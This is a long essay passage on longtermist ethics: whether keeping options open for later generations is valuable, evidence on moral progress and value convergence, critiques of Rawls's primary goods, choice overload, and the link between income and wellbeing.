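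The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes at length, made the same argument earlier. He thinks most expected future suffering comes from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people have gained control, and relatively little from plans that careful thinkers adopt after years of reflection. Leaving the decision to later generations therefore protects against bad futures mainly when wise and modest people are already in charge, and they would have avoided most of the damage anyway.

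The break-even calculation can accommodate this objection. It has assumed that the chance of a like-minded chooser is the same whether the step is good or bad. Suppose instead that the chance is 90 per cent if the step is good and 50 per cent if it is bad, and that any other chooser always acts. The overall chance is 70 per cent, which would make waiting worth 6 if the chance did not depend on whether the step is good. But both kinds of chooser take a good step, so the 90 per cent figure does not affect the result. If the step is bad, there is a 50 per cent chance that the chooser takes it anyway, so waiting is worth 20 − 15 − 5 = 0.

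Valuing the option therefore requires estimating the chance that later choosers will refuse when refusing is right. This chance is probably lower than the overall chance that they are like-minded, because bad values are a likely cause of both a harmful settlement and an unwillingness to call it off.

Competition and distance could have the same effect. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer quoted in the post, points out that if settlers leave before humanity has finished reflecting, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate later. Humans could also have no decision left to make if AI systems permanently took power from them.

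A commenter on the post doubts that even thoughtful people in full control would make choices the commenter considers good. Such people might accept an enormous risk of suffering for the sake of enormous benefits, or endorse severe punishment. The commenter adds that the option value argument works best when the person keeping the option open is also the one who will use it. Another commenter complains that the post's title is too broad, because the objection applies only to preserving options by preventing extinction. This seems right, since keeping a forest standing for ten years, for example, doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the galaxy.

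### What remains of the argument

Gloor thinks option value still makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. He says it counts because some risk of a bad outcome would remain even after long reflection, and later people could reduce it. They might also discover something that changes the whole picture, for example that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere is a bigger danger than causing it.

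In his last case, many people come to believe, after long reflection, that creating very good lives is extremely important. They would then probably work hard to create such lives, so the future would be better by that standard than we would now expect. According to this view, then, survival is worth most in the worlds where the view prevails.

In another reply, Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that letting later agents choose among strategies can be harmful if those agents have bad values or poor judgment. But they think the narrower option of declining to settle space will very rarely have negative value, because people who decline for altruistic reasons are unlikely to do so in exactly the cases where settlement would have been good.

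The +40/−60 example helps reconcile this with the earlier negative values. If later people will take the step regardless, it is worth −10 on average. Being able to refuse adds 30 for a like-minded chooser, who uses it to avoid the bad outcome, and 0 for one who always acts. It is harmful, at −20, only for someone who refuses when the step is good and accepts when it is bad, and such people should be rare. Subtracting 5 for the wait gives totals of 15, −15 and −35, as before.

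So the option to refuse can have positive value even if survival is a bad bet overall, because survival also makes it possible for someone to go ahead. I think Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right about the option to refuse, but that doesn't by itself answer someone who fears that later people will settle space badly.

They argue for preventing extinction mostly on other grounds. They expect later agents' aims to range from similar to ours to unrelated to ours, and only rarely to be the opposite. Good futures should then contain more value than bad ones contain harm, because some people will deliberately use resources to create what we value, and very few to create what we abhor. If humanity died out, aliens or another species from Earth might settle space instead, possibly with worse results. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent lesser catastrophes and encourage peace and cooperation.

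Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore conclude that reducing extinction risk is positive on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They admit that it looks roughly neutral to someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering, expects to keep that view after reflection, and also holds unusual values.

None of these critics of the option value argument recommends hastening extinction. Oswald-Drummond explicitly rejects that reading and calls for some effort to improve the future if humanity survives. The invented numbers in the two-by-two table support this advice. The option of staying at home added 2.5 to the average, while raising the chance of good actors from 50 to 55 per cent would add about 5 more, enough to make the average positive.

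## Judging whether later agents will choose better

Leaving a decision to later people is worthwhile only if they are likely enough to refuse a harmful step. Defenders of waiting often say later people will be wiser, which can mean they will know more, reason more soundly, have better values or coordinate better.

The historical evidence that later agents choose better is strongest for knowledge, but it doesn't carry over to values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025 people were killing over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, even though biologists had learned a great deal about animals since 1900.

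Knowledge helps resolve moral disagreements that are really about facts. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may just be predicting different effects, and better evidence could bring them to agree. It would not help if they agreed about the effects but disagreed about whether a patient may choose to die. Sounder reasoning has a similar limit. Someone who cares about dogs but not pigs can remove the inconsistency by caring about pigs, or by ceasing to care about dogs. More power to act together is useful only if the agents' values are good, and otherwise makes things worse.

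### What "better values" could mean

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, later people could have better values, just as modern astronomers have better theories than earlier ones did. To choose better, though, later people would also have to act on what they found, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the moral truth would strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, many will avoid learning inconvenient ones, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate them, people may accept the truth and do nothing. A realist who expects later agents to choose better therefore needs evidence that they will care about the moral truth as well as find it.

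Better values could instead be those we would endorse after ideal reflection, which is the standard Brauner and Grosse-Holz used. But people who start with different intuitions may reach different conclusions without making any mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a random walk. If two people start from the same view and each take steps in random directions, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 times as many steps they are, on average, ten times as far apart. Today's agreement may partly reflect how little reflecting anyone has done. By this standard, a decision-maker should trust later agents who start close to her own views and reflect in ways she approves of, and should trust remote descendants less.

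Or perhaps values change without getting better or worse. A planner can still serve later people's tastes, as with the oil in the earlier example, but she has no reason to think those people are more likely to be right than she is. If she wants her own aims to prevail, all that matters is how similar their aims will be to hers.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a standard that requires no independent moral truths. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* summarises his view that people invented morality to extend their limited sympathy for one another. In his view, societies progress by changing their moral practices to overcome the problems they face, and there is no final goal. Kitcher thinks moral insight comes from conversations that include everyone a problem affects, including future generations. He would presumably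 base his trust in later agents on how they decide, especially on whom they leave out.

### Abolition and other reforms

The best evidence that values improve is that people have given up practices almost everyone now condemns. Slavery lasted for millennia and is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. We can call these changes progress without a complete moral theory. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) recommends choosing a plausible standard, such as protecting people's vital interests, and checking whether events met it.

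The philosopher Michael Huemer, a realist, thinks that such reforms show people discovering moral truths. Attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and colonialism all moved in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every society, and the changes fit a single ethic of equal respect. That ethic also conflicts with beliefs that culture and natural selection tend to encourage, such as that one's own group matters most. In his account, reformers whose moral views are slightly more accurate than their neighbours' move society a little closer to the truth, and the next reformers start from there.

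However, the reforms were less independent than this suggests. Campaigners against slavery influenced campaigners for women's rights, and Britain pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade. Reforms that countries copied from one another or adopted under pressure provide much less evidence than separate discoveries would.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are only conditionally optimistic about moral progress. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect predators while developing, because armour takes resources to grow. Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility to outsiders similarly develops when people detect violence, disease or competition for scarce resources, and lessens when they are safe and can gain from cooperating. On this view, concern for outsiders is a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable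 conditions.

A false threat can be enough. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats, and Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told German teachers to teach the Golden Rule but apply it only to "racial comrades". Germany's scientific knowledge did not prevent this.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, how likely later agents are to share our values depends on how safe they feel. A rich civilisation might deserve considerable trust when at peace but much less while racing a rival to another star system, even though it would know just as much.

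### Learning, drift and selection

Anyone who judges history by today's values will find that it leads towards those values, whichever way it went. Forethought's essay illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which each person on a beach at sunset sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

One way to correct for this bias is to look for changes that were bad by your own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill do this for total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. If American women had continued to average at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so a total utilitarian might count the fall in family size as an enormous loss. People easily overlook such losses because the views on which they count as losses are often unpopular.

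The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, that the steadiness of the liberal trend counts against Huemer. A rational learner's opinions should move up and down unpredictably, because someone who is 60 per cent sure that slavery is wrong, but expects to be 80 per cent sure after more thought, should be 80 per cent sure already. This argument is weaker than it looks, because real people are slow to abandon what they grew up believing and so could drift steadily towards a truth that ideal reasoners would have accepted at once.

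Hanson's other argument is stronger. Richer nations hold more liberal values, nations become more liberal as they grow richer, and values change unusually fast when wealth does. He concludes that wealth explains most of the trend toward liberal values, and suggests that it removes the fear that once turned foragers into farmers. If so, values change with material conditions and could change back. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that liberal values may have spread because they help industrial economies, an advantage that could disappear once AI has made human labour worthless. Nathan Cofnas instead attributes the trend to self-interest, but Arvan (2021) disputes this explanation in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*.

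Values can also spread simply because the people who hold them save more or have more children. Suppose a patient group starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and increases it by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years the patient group owns about 57 per cent. This could favour altruists, who have reason to save for others, but it would equally favour a patient group with a terrible ideology.

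### Have national values converged?

The World Values Survey provides a more direct test of convergence, though over only four decades. All seven of its waves between 1981 and 2022 included the same 40 questions about values. Seventy-six countries took part at least twice, with a total of 406,185 respondents. One can test for convergence by putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging the answers within each country, and checking whether the national averages moved closer together.

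Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between them grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When Australia and Pakistan first took part, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

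The divergence also appears among the 18 countries that took part at least five times, so it isn't just a result of the survey adding more varied countries. But it slowed. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change in the 2010s. Moorhouse and MacAskill also caution that such results depend on which values researchers measure. Answers to forty questions on topics that include divorce and euthanasia, but not slavery, can't refute Huemer's claim about centuries of reform.

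These data also fit Hanson's theory poorly. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled after 2000, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Wealth seems to change values differently in different places.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of everyday behaviour, which found a general loosening. Countries' norms can shift in the same direction and still become less alike, so a planner can't estimate how like-minded later people will be without asking which of them will decide.

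### Agreeing on the good, or trading

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be motivated to bring it about. They think this is unlikely, assuming that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

People agree on the value of health and wealth, but these help with almost any aim. Once technology has supplied them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might want to become a mind in uniform bliss, while someone who values fulfilled preferences might see little worth in that. Some agreement is also just conformity. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under federal pressure, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

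Past reforms may also be a poor guide because many relied on the victims' protests. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't organise protests. Engineers could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and so wouldn't protest even if it were wrong.

The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. This weakens the argument that greater wealth might make people more altruistic because a billionaire gains little from another million.

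Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* has a similar example. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, while deep ecologists want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of a total victory worth 100, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, which might be worth about 60 to each side.

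Threats could ruin such bargains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. If harms and benefits count equally, total value falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If harms count 100 times as much as benefits, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1.

The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's view of whether trade would produce a mostly great future.

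| What the correct moral view implies | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and benefits can make up for harms | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, but harms count far more than benefits | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and benefits can't make up for harms | Unlikely, and possibly bad overall | Likely |
| Value keeps rising with resources | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things, and worse if harms count heavily | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things |

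The outlook in the last row is pessimistic because two groups that each want every galaxy for a different, very specific use have little to offer each other. Trade can also fail if a small group holds all the power, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. Extinction, an early irreversible step or uncontrolled competition could prevent both trade and agreement.

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. These arguments have raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

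His remaining pessimism applies only partly to the decision about a single step. Later choosers can disagree with us about the best future and still refuse a step that they and we would both consider terrible. They are less likely to refuse if people disagree about whether the step is harmful, as they would if it created trillions of digital minds.

### When AI systems advise or decide

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and expose bad arguments, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. But people will choose their advisers, and politicians usually pick ones who share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. People may also reject conclusions that they could appreciate only after a very long period of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare conveying such conclusions to explaining online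 privacy to a Sumerian priest.

AI advisers could also shift people's values. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, hundreds of millions of people already consult AI about therapy, political opinions and how to treat others. If many of them use the same system, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a moral question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow one adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

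To test whether advice passes on values and doesn't just correct mistakes, researchers could give similar groups of people advisers with different characters and see whether each group moves towards its own adviser's views.

People could also lose their influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments might hand decisions to AI one by one because it made each decision better or more cheaply. If the economy no longer needed human workers, governments would have less reason to listen to people. Humans might then still have the legal right to call off a settlement mission long after they had lost the practical ability to do it.

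If AI systems make the later choices, the history of human reform is little evidence of what their values will be. People also disagree about whether it would be bad for AI systems to choose. A contributor to *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts the view that a future decided by AI successors might contain nothing we care about, however carefully they reflect, with the view that a great future must differ radically from humanity today, perhaps including in who lives in it.

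Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is harder than it seems to defend trusting human descendants in general but not AI, as many people would. If good arguments, or the experience of good things, lead minds towards moral truth, they might lead AI systems there too. If humans would agree only because they start out alike, their similarity is probably too weak to produce agreement on anything as specific as the best use of a galaxy. The argument is mainly a reason to trust distant human descendants less, since it doesn't show that any particular AI system has good aims.

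### Estimating the chance

To estimate the chance of a like-minded chooser, you can start by naming the decision, the people or systems likely to make it, and what you mean by better values. The estimate assumes that the step is bad, because that is when you need the chooser to refuse. You can then estimate the following chances in order, assuming each time that the earlier conditions hold. The figures here are invented.

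1. Someone still has the power to stop the step: 0.8.
2. They know what it would do: 0.9.
3. They reason soundly about it: 0.9.
4. They care enough about the harm to refuse: 0.7.

Multiplying these gives about 0.454. In the +40/−60 example, if everyone would take a good step and anyone who fails any of these conditions would also take a bad one, waiting is worth 15 − 30 × (1 − 0.454), or about −1.4. A ban would be slightly better, since waiting beats a ban only when the chance is above 0.5. If the last figure were 0.85, waiting would be worth about +1.5.

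The last figure is the hardest to estimate. It should be lower if the victims can't protest, if refusing would require a large sacrifice, or if the choosers feel threatened. It also depends on the standard for judging outcomes. Someone who judges them by whatever later people value can set the figure close to 1, which would make waiting worth about 4.4. Evidence about the future can't settle which standard to use, so anyone giving an honest estimate has to state the one they used.

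Several signs suggest that an estimate is wishful:

- All the evidence for it concerns science or technology.
- It relies on past reforms, but its author can't name any moral change that was for the worse.
- The chooser is "humanity", with no institution that could actually refuse.
- It treats agreement about health and prosperity as agreement about what they are for.
- It stays the same when its author supposes that the step is bad.
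- No choice by later people would count against it, because its author would take any disagreement as proof that they had seen further.

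## Testing whether wealth, power and choice serve every aim

Nobody knows exactly what later people will want, so a planner might try to leave them things that are useful for almost any aim. The charter's fourth premise is that wealth and power are useful in this way, and clause A makes much the same assumption about options. If that is right, governments can pursue wealth, power and options without first agreeing on what makes a life or a society good.

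### Rawls's primary goods

John Rawls needed goods of this kind for a thought experiment about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), a revision of his 1971 book, he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, their talents or even what they want out of life. To give them some basis for choosing, Rawls had them assume that they would want more, not fewer, of the primary goods, which by his original definition rational people want whatever else they want. In a 1982 essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, he listed five kinds:

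- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect

The people behind the veil know nothing else about their own aims, so the experiment gives acceptable results only if primary goods are neutral between whatever aims those people turn out to have, as Kis (2002) points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*. Kis thinks the goods are not neutral, and blames the whole idea of a contract based on consensus.

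Rawls knew that some people might not want more of these goods, for religious or other reasons. He still thought it rational for people to assume they would want more, since they are "not compelled to accept more" than they wish.

### The objections of 1973 and Rawls's reply

Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that more wealth does not serve every aim, using the example of a socialist whose idea of a good life is hindered by wanting more wealth. As Adrian Piper summarises the objection in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, choosers who prefer more wealth will help to create a society based on that preference, which the socialist could not accept. Refusing her own share would do little for her if she also wants neighbours and workmates who don't care about getting richer.

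In *Rawls on Justice*, a review published the same year, Thomas Nagel argued more broadly that primary goods may be of some use to everyone but help some ways of life more than others. They are more useful to someone who wants to pursue a private plan without interference than to someone who thinks people can live well only in a particular kind of community or under particular economic relations. With equal shares of money and liberty, the first person can start right away, but the second must first persuade other people to live that way too.

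In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls replied that wealth is legal control over things that meet people's needs, and that churches and other associations hold it as well as individuals. Even a commune needs land and housing. The preference for more also belonged to the imaginary people who choose society's rules, and *A Theory of Justice* had already warned against confusing their motives with those of real people living under those rules.

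Rawls replied to Nagel that justice requires a fair background of equal liberty and toleration, not an equal chance of success for every way of life. He suggested that if a way of life can't keep its followers under those conditions, its passing may be no cause for regret. He was more sympathetic in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he accepted Isaiah Berlin's view that every social world involves some loss.

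This reply gives up neutrality of effect, which almost no policy has anyway. Rawls later gave up more by basing primary goods on a moral ideal of the person. In the preface to the revised edition, he admitted that his original account was ambiguous about whether they rested on that ideal or on facts of human psychology. He now defined them as what people need as free and equal citizens, who can act on a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Someone who rejects that ideal of citizenship, perhaps because she thinks a good life consists in obeying an inherited tradition, no longer has the same reason to accept the list of primary goods.

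In the 1982 essay, he also limited the use of primary goods to questions of justice about a society's basic institutions. He denied that it was possible, or even desirable, to help everyone advance their aims whatever those were, since some people may want to oppress others for its own sake.

In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) argues that charges of individualist bias misread liberal theory but raise important questions about how the state, society and culture are related. Even if he is right about individualism, Rawls's original definition is not necessarily defensible, since Rawls himself had replaced it.

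Measuring what people can do instead of what they own doesn't help either. Amartya Sen objected to using primary goods as the measure because the same income gives less freedom of movement to a person who needs a wheelchair. He and Martha Nussbaum proposed judging societies by people's capabilities, their real opportunities to do and be various things. They called this neutral because they thought capabilities, like primary goods, are rational to want whatever else one wants. Nelson (2008), in *From Primary Goods to Capabilities*, argues that this defence fails, and that its failure casts doubt on Rawls's account as well. Parents who want their children to stay on the farm, for example, may not welcome lessons that equip the children to leave. Lowry, in *Beyond Equality of What*, concludes that liberals can't answer Sen while remaining neutral in the usual sense, since compensating people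 for what they can't do requires deciding which inabilities matter.

### From a person's wealth to a civilisation's

MacAskill's concept of societal primary goods, which include material abundance and technological capability, extends Rawls's definition of primary goods from persons to societies. But people who don't want more wealth can usually decline it for themselves, while they can't choose whether their neighbours are rich.

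Suppose a potter earns $20,000 a year, spends $5,000 of it on rent, and wants no more money. If everyone else's income doubles and rents double too, her rent rises to $10,000, half her income. The local bus may also stop running because nearly everyone else has a car. She can no longer live as she did, even though she took none of the new wealth.

A wealthy society can protect people who want to live differently. The number of Amish in North America, for instance, rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. They had legal protections, including a 1972 US Supreme Court ruling that let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Wealth makes such exemptions easier to afford, but a wealthy society can still refuse to grant them.

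The extension also drops two safeguards. Rawls gave basic liberties priority, so a society able to secure them may not trade them for more wealth. He also judged inequalities of wealth by what the worst-off group could expect. "Material abundance" describes only the total amount of goods. If 100 people produce 10,000 units and one of them takes 9,901, each of the others gets one. MacAskill would surely not call this a viatopia, since he also wants decision procedures that help people to realise what they value, but the idea of abundance alone does not rule it out.

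Technological capability raises a further problem because it can help everyone in a society, including people whose aims conflict. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could destroy a city. If 1,000 people can build one, the expected number of attackers is 0.0001. If cheaper technology lets a billion people build one, it is 100. Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by imagining that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Physicists could not have known beforehand that it would be so much harder.

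Better technology can also improve defences, and MacAskill's list includes coordination and very low levels of catastrophic risk. But in that case capability is useful only if those other goods keep up with it, and a planner may need to slow its growth until they do. This is a much weaker claim than saying that capability helps a society achieve any aim.

Piper observes that Rawls's critics in the 1970s treated the people behind the veil of ignorance as mature adults with continuing lives, who would later rediscover their convictions. Rawls could answer that these people were only theoretical, but governments signing a charter can't, because their citizens already have convictions, and some believe that a much richer society would be worse.

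Rawls's later argument may suggest a better defence. A society that wants to examine its aims, revise them and cooperate fairly needs education, free discussion and enough wealth for everyone to take part. This supports growth up to some level, but not obviously beyond it. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* considers a reading on which primary goods are tools for carrying out a plan, like a climber's boots. A climber needs a pair of boots, but many extra pairs won't help her climb higher.

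### Options that harm people who never use them

Extra options can harm people, although choice looks safer than wealth because people can apparently ignore options they don't want. A longer menu never hurts the diner in Kreps's model, and it hurts the diner in Gul and Pesendorfer's model only when something on the menu tempts her. An option can also harm someone who feels no temptation, because other people know she has it.

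In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used the secret ballot as an example of how having fewer options can protect people. If voters can prove how they voted, an employer can threaten to sack those who vote the wrong way. A compulsory secret ballot makes the threat pointless because voters can no longer prove how they voted. Making secrecy optional would not work nearly as well, since the employer could punish anyone who chose it. By the same reasoning, a government that can hand over vast resources immediately is easier to blackmail than one that can't.

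The philosopher David Velleman argues that being given an option can harm someone even when nobody intends harm. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), he notes that a person invited to dinner can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent by default. If she stays away, she has chosen to, and her host may expect a reason. Likewise, a seriously ill patient who is offered the option to die can no longer stay alive by default. The patient may have wanted to go on living without having to decide to, and may now feel obliged to justify the cost and trouble to relatives. Choosing to live, even if that is the right choice, doesn't bring back the situation in which no choice was needed.

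In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argued that more choice is not always better, even for rational people. He pointed to the burden of deciding and to the responsibility that comes with being able to choose. For example, once parents can test a fetus for a disability, others may hold them responsible for having a disabled child, whether or not they take the test. Dworkin still thought it valuable in itself for others to recognise a person as capable of choosing.

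These examples don't show that governments should remove such options, because some people need them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 patients in 100 would each gain 50 from being able to choose death, while the other 95 would each lose 2 from having to consider it. The option would be worth 250 − 190 = 60 overall. If the other 95 each lost 3 instead, it would be worth 250 − 285 = −35. Under Kelly's rule that added choice is good in itself, the option would count as good in both cases.

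### Choice overload

People may also have too many options. *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000) describes an experiment in which shoppers could taste jams from a display of either 24 or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at it bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

Later studies were less consistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was 0.02 standard deviations, which is almost zero, but the results varied widely. More options made people less satisfied or less likely to choose in some experiments and had the opposite effect in others.

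*Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results covering 7,202 participants and found that larger assortments did cause overload. Its conclusion differs from the finding of no average effect mainly because it modelled the conditions of each choice. Overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, or people were unsure of their preferences. It also depended on whether people had to pick something or were only browsing. An average effect of zero is compatible with harm under some conditions and benefit under others. But researchers who sort experiments by condition after seeing the results can make the pattern look neater than it is, so the average harm is less certain than the fact that conditions matter.

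Most of these experiments involved consumer goods, and choosing between products differs from choosing a civilisation's future. One finding is still relevant to open-ended proposals, because overload is more likely when people are unsure of their own preferences, and these proposals are meant to keep options open for people who don't yet know what they want.

### Income and wellbeing

Nearly everyone wants wellbeing to some degree, so if wealth serves any aim, it should serve this one. The economist Richard Easterlin cast doubt on this in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but the average American had not become lastingly happier as the country grew richer after the Second World War. He suggested that people compare themselves with one another, so a general rise in income leaves them about as happy as before.

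In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) used data from many more countries and found that each doubling of income is associated with roughly the same gain in life satisfaction. The pattern was similar between rich and poor people and between rich and poor countries, and they found no income level at which the gains stopped. In Japan, a famous example of growth without greater happiness, changes in the survey questions had hidden an increase in life satisfaction.

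Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) argue in *The Easterlin Paradox* that happiness and income rise and fall together over a few years, but their long-run trends are not significantly related. In China, for example, output per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, while life satisfaction fell for years and then only partly recovered. Unemployment and the loss of job security probably explain much of that fall, so China's case shows that growth can fail to raise satisfaction, but not that it has no effect. The American case is harder for Easterlin's critics to explain, because income per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s without any lasting rise in average happiness.

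Psychologists separately disagreed about whether day-to-day feelings keep improving as income rises. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, reported that Americans' emotional wellbeing stopped improving at around $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, asked 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt and found no plateau.

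Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they concluded that the earlier yes-or-no questions could detect unhappiness but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Among roughly the unhappiest fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it kept rising at a steady rate, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

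In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth extended the comparison to people worth millions of dollars, who were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people earning $500,000 a year. The millionaires came from separate surveys, so other differences could explain part of the gap. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues reported an exception to the link between money and satisfaction. They surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities, most of which had very little cash. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, similar to that of many wealthy countries.

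Windfalls provide better evidence of cause and effect. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, found that large prizes raised Swedish winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Money therefore seems to make people more satisfied. But lottery winners get richer while everyone else stays the same, so some of their satisfaction may come from having more than others, a benefit that growth doesn't provide when it makes everyone richer.

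We can infer little from this about societies many times richer than ours. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly in line with comparisons between countries. A society that averages 7 would reach 10 after six doublings, which would make it 64 times richer. At 2 per cent growth this would take about 210 years. After 1,000 years income would be about 400 million times higher, and the formula would give a score of 21. The trend must therefore break down somewhere, or the scale must stop measuring what matters, and we can't tell where from existing data. Life satisfaction is also only one aim. Schwartz's socialist might accept that people in a richer society are more satisfied and still think that they live worse.

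### Naming the aim and the loser

A claim that a good is useful for every aim is easier to check one aim at a time. One can name a specific aim, check whether the good advances it, and record whose aim it sets back. Wealth, power and choice might be tested as follows.

| Good | An aim it advances | An aim it can set back |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Paying for hospitals and medical research | Living in a society that isn't preoccupied with getting richer |
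| Technological capability | Detecting and deflecting asteroids | Keeping weapons of mass destruction away from small groups |
| More choice for individuals | Leaving a cruel marriage or a dangerous job | Preserving a small language that survives only if most young people stay |
| Power to enforce agreements | Preventing war | Letting small communities govern themselves |

The aims tested should include some that are hard to measure. In *The diversity of goods*, the philosopher Charles Taylor compares theorists who consider only the least disputed goods, such as happiness, to a drunk who looks for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there. One of Taylor's examples is self-government, which many citizens prefer to life under even an enlightened despot.

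A loss entered in the last column may be justified. The cure for a disease may matter far more than the survival of a custom, and some aims, such as oppressing others, deserve to fail. But the entry should include how large the loss is and whether anyone can repair it. A government that pursues growth could hold down the potter's rent or keep her bus running at modest cost, but it could not give Schwartz's socialist the society she wanted without changing what most other people want.

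## Choosing between growth and a stationary economy as the default

Clause B of the charter tells governments to raise output as fast as safety allows, which makes growth the default for every country, however rich. If wealth doesn't serve every aim, this default needs a defence of its own, and so does the alternative, an economy that levels off.

### The case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known recent case for growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* identifies three claims behind his case: that greater wealth generally makes people happier, that future wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, and that several things besides happiness matter, including some basic human rights.

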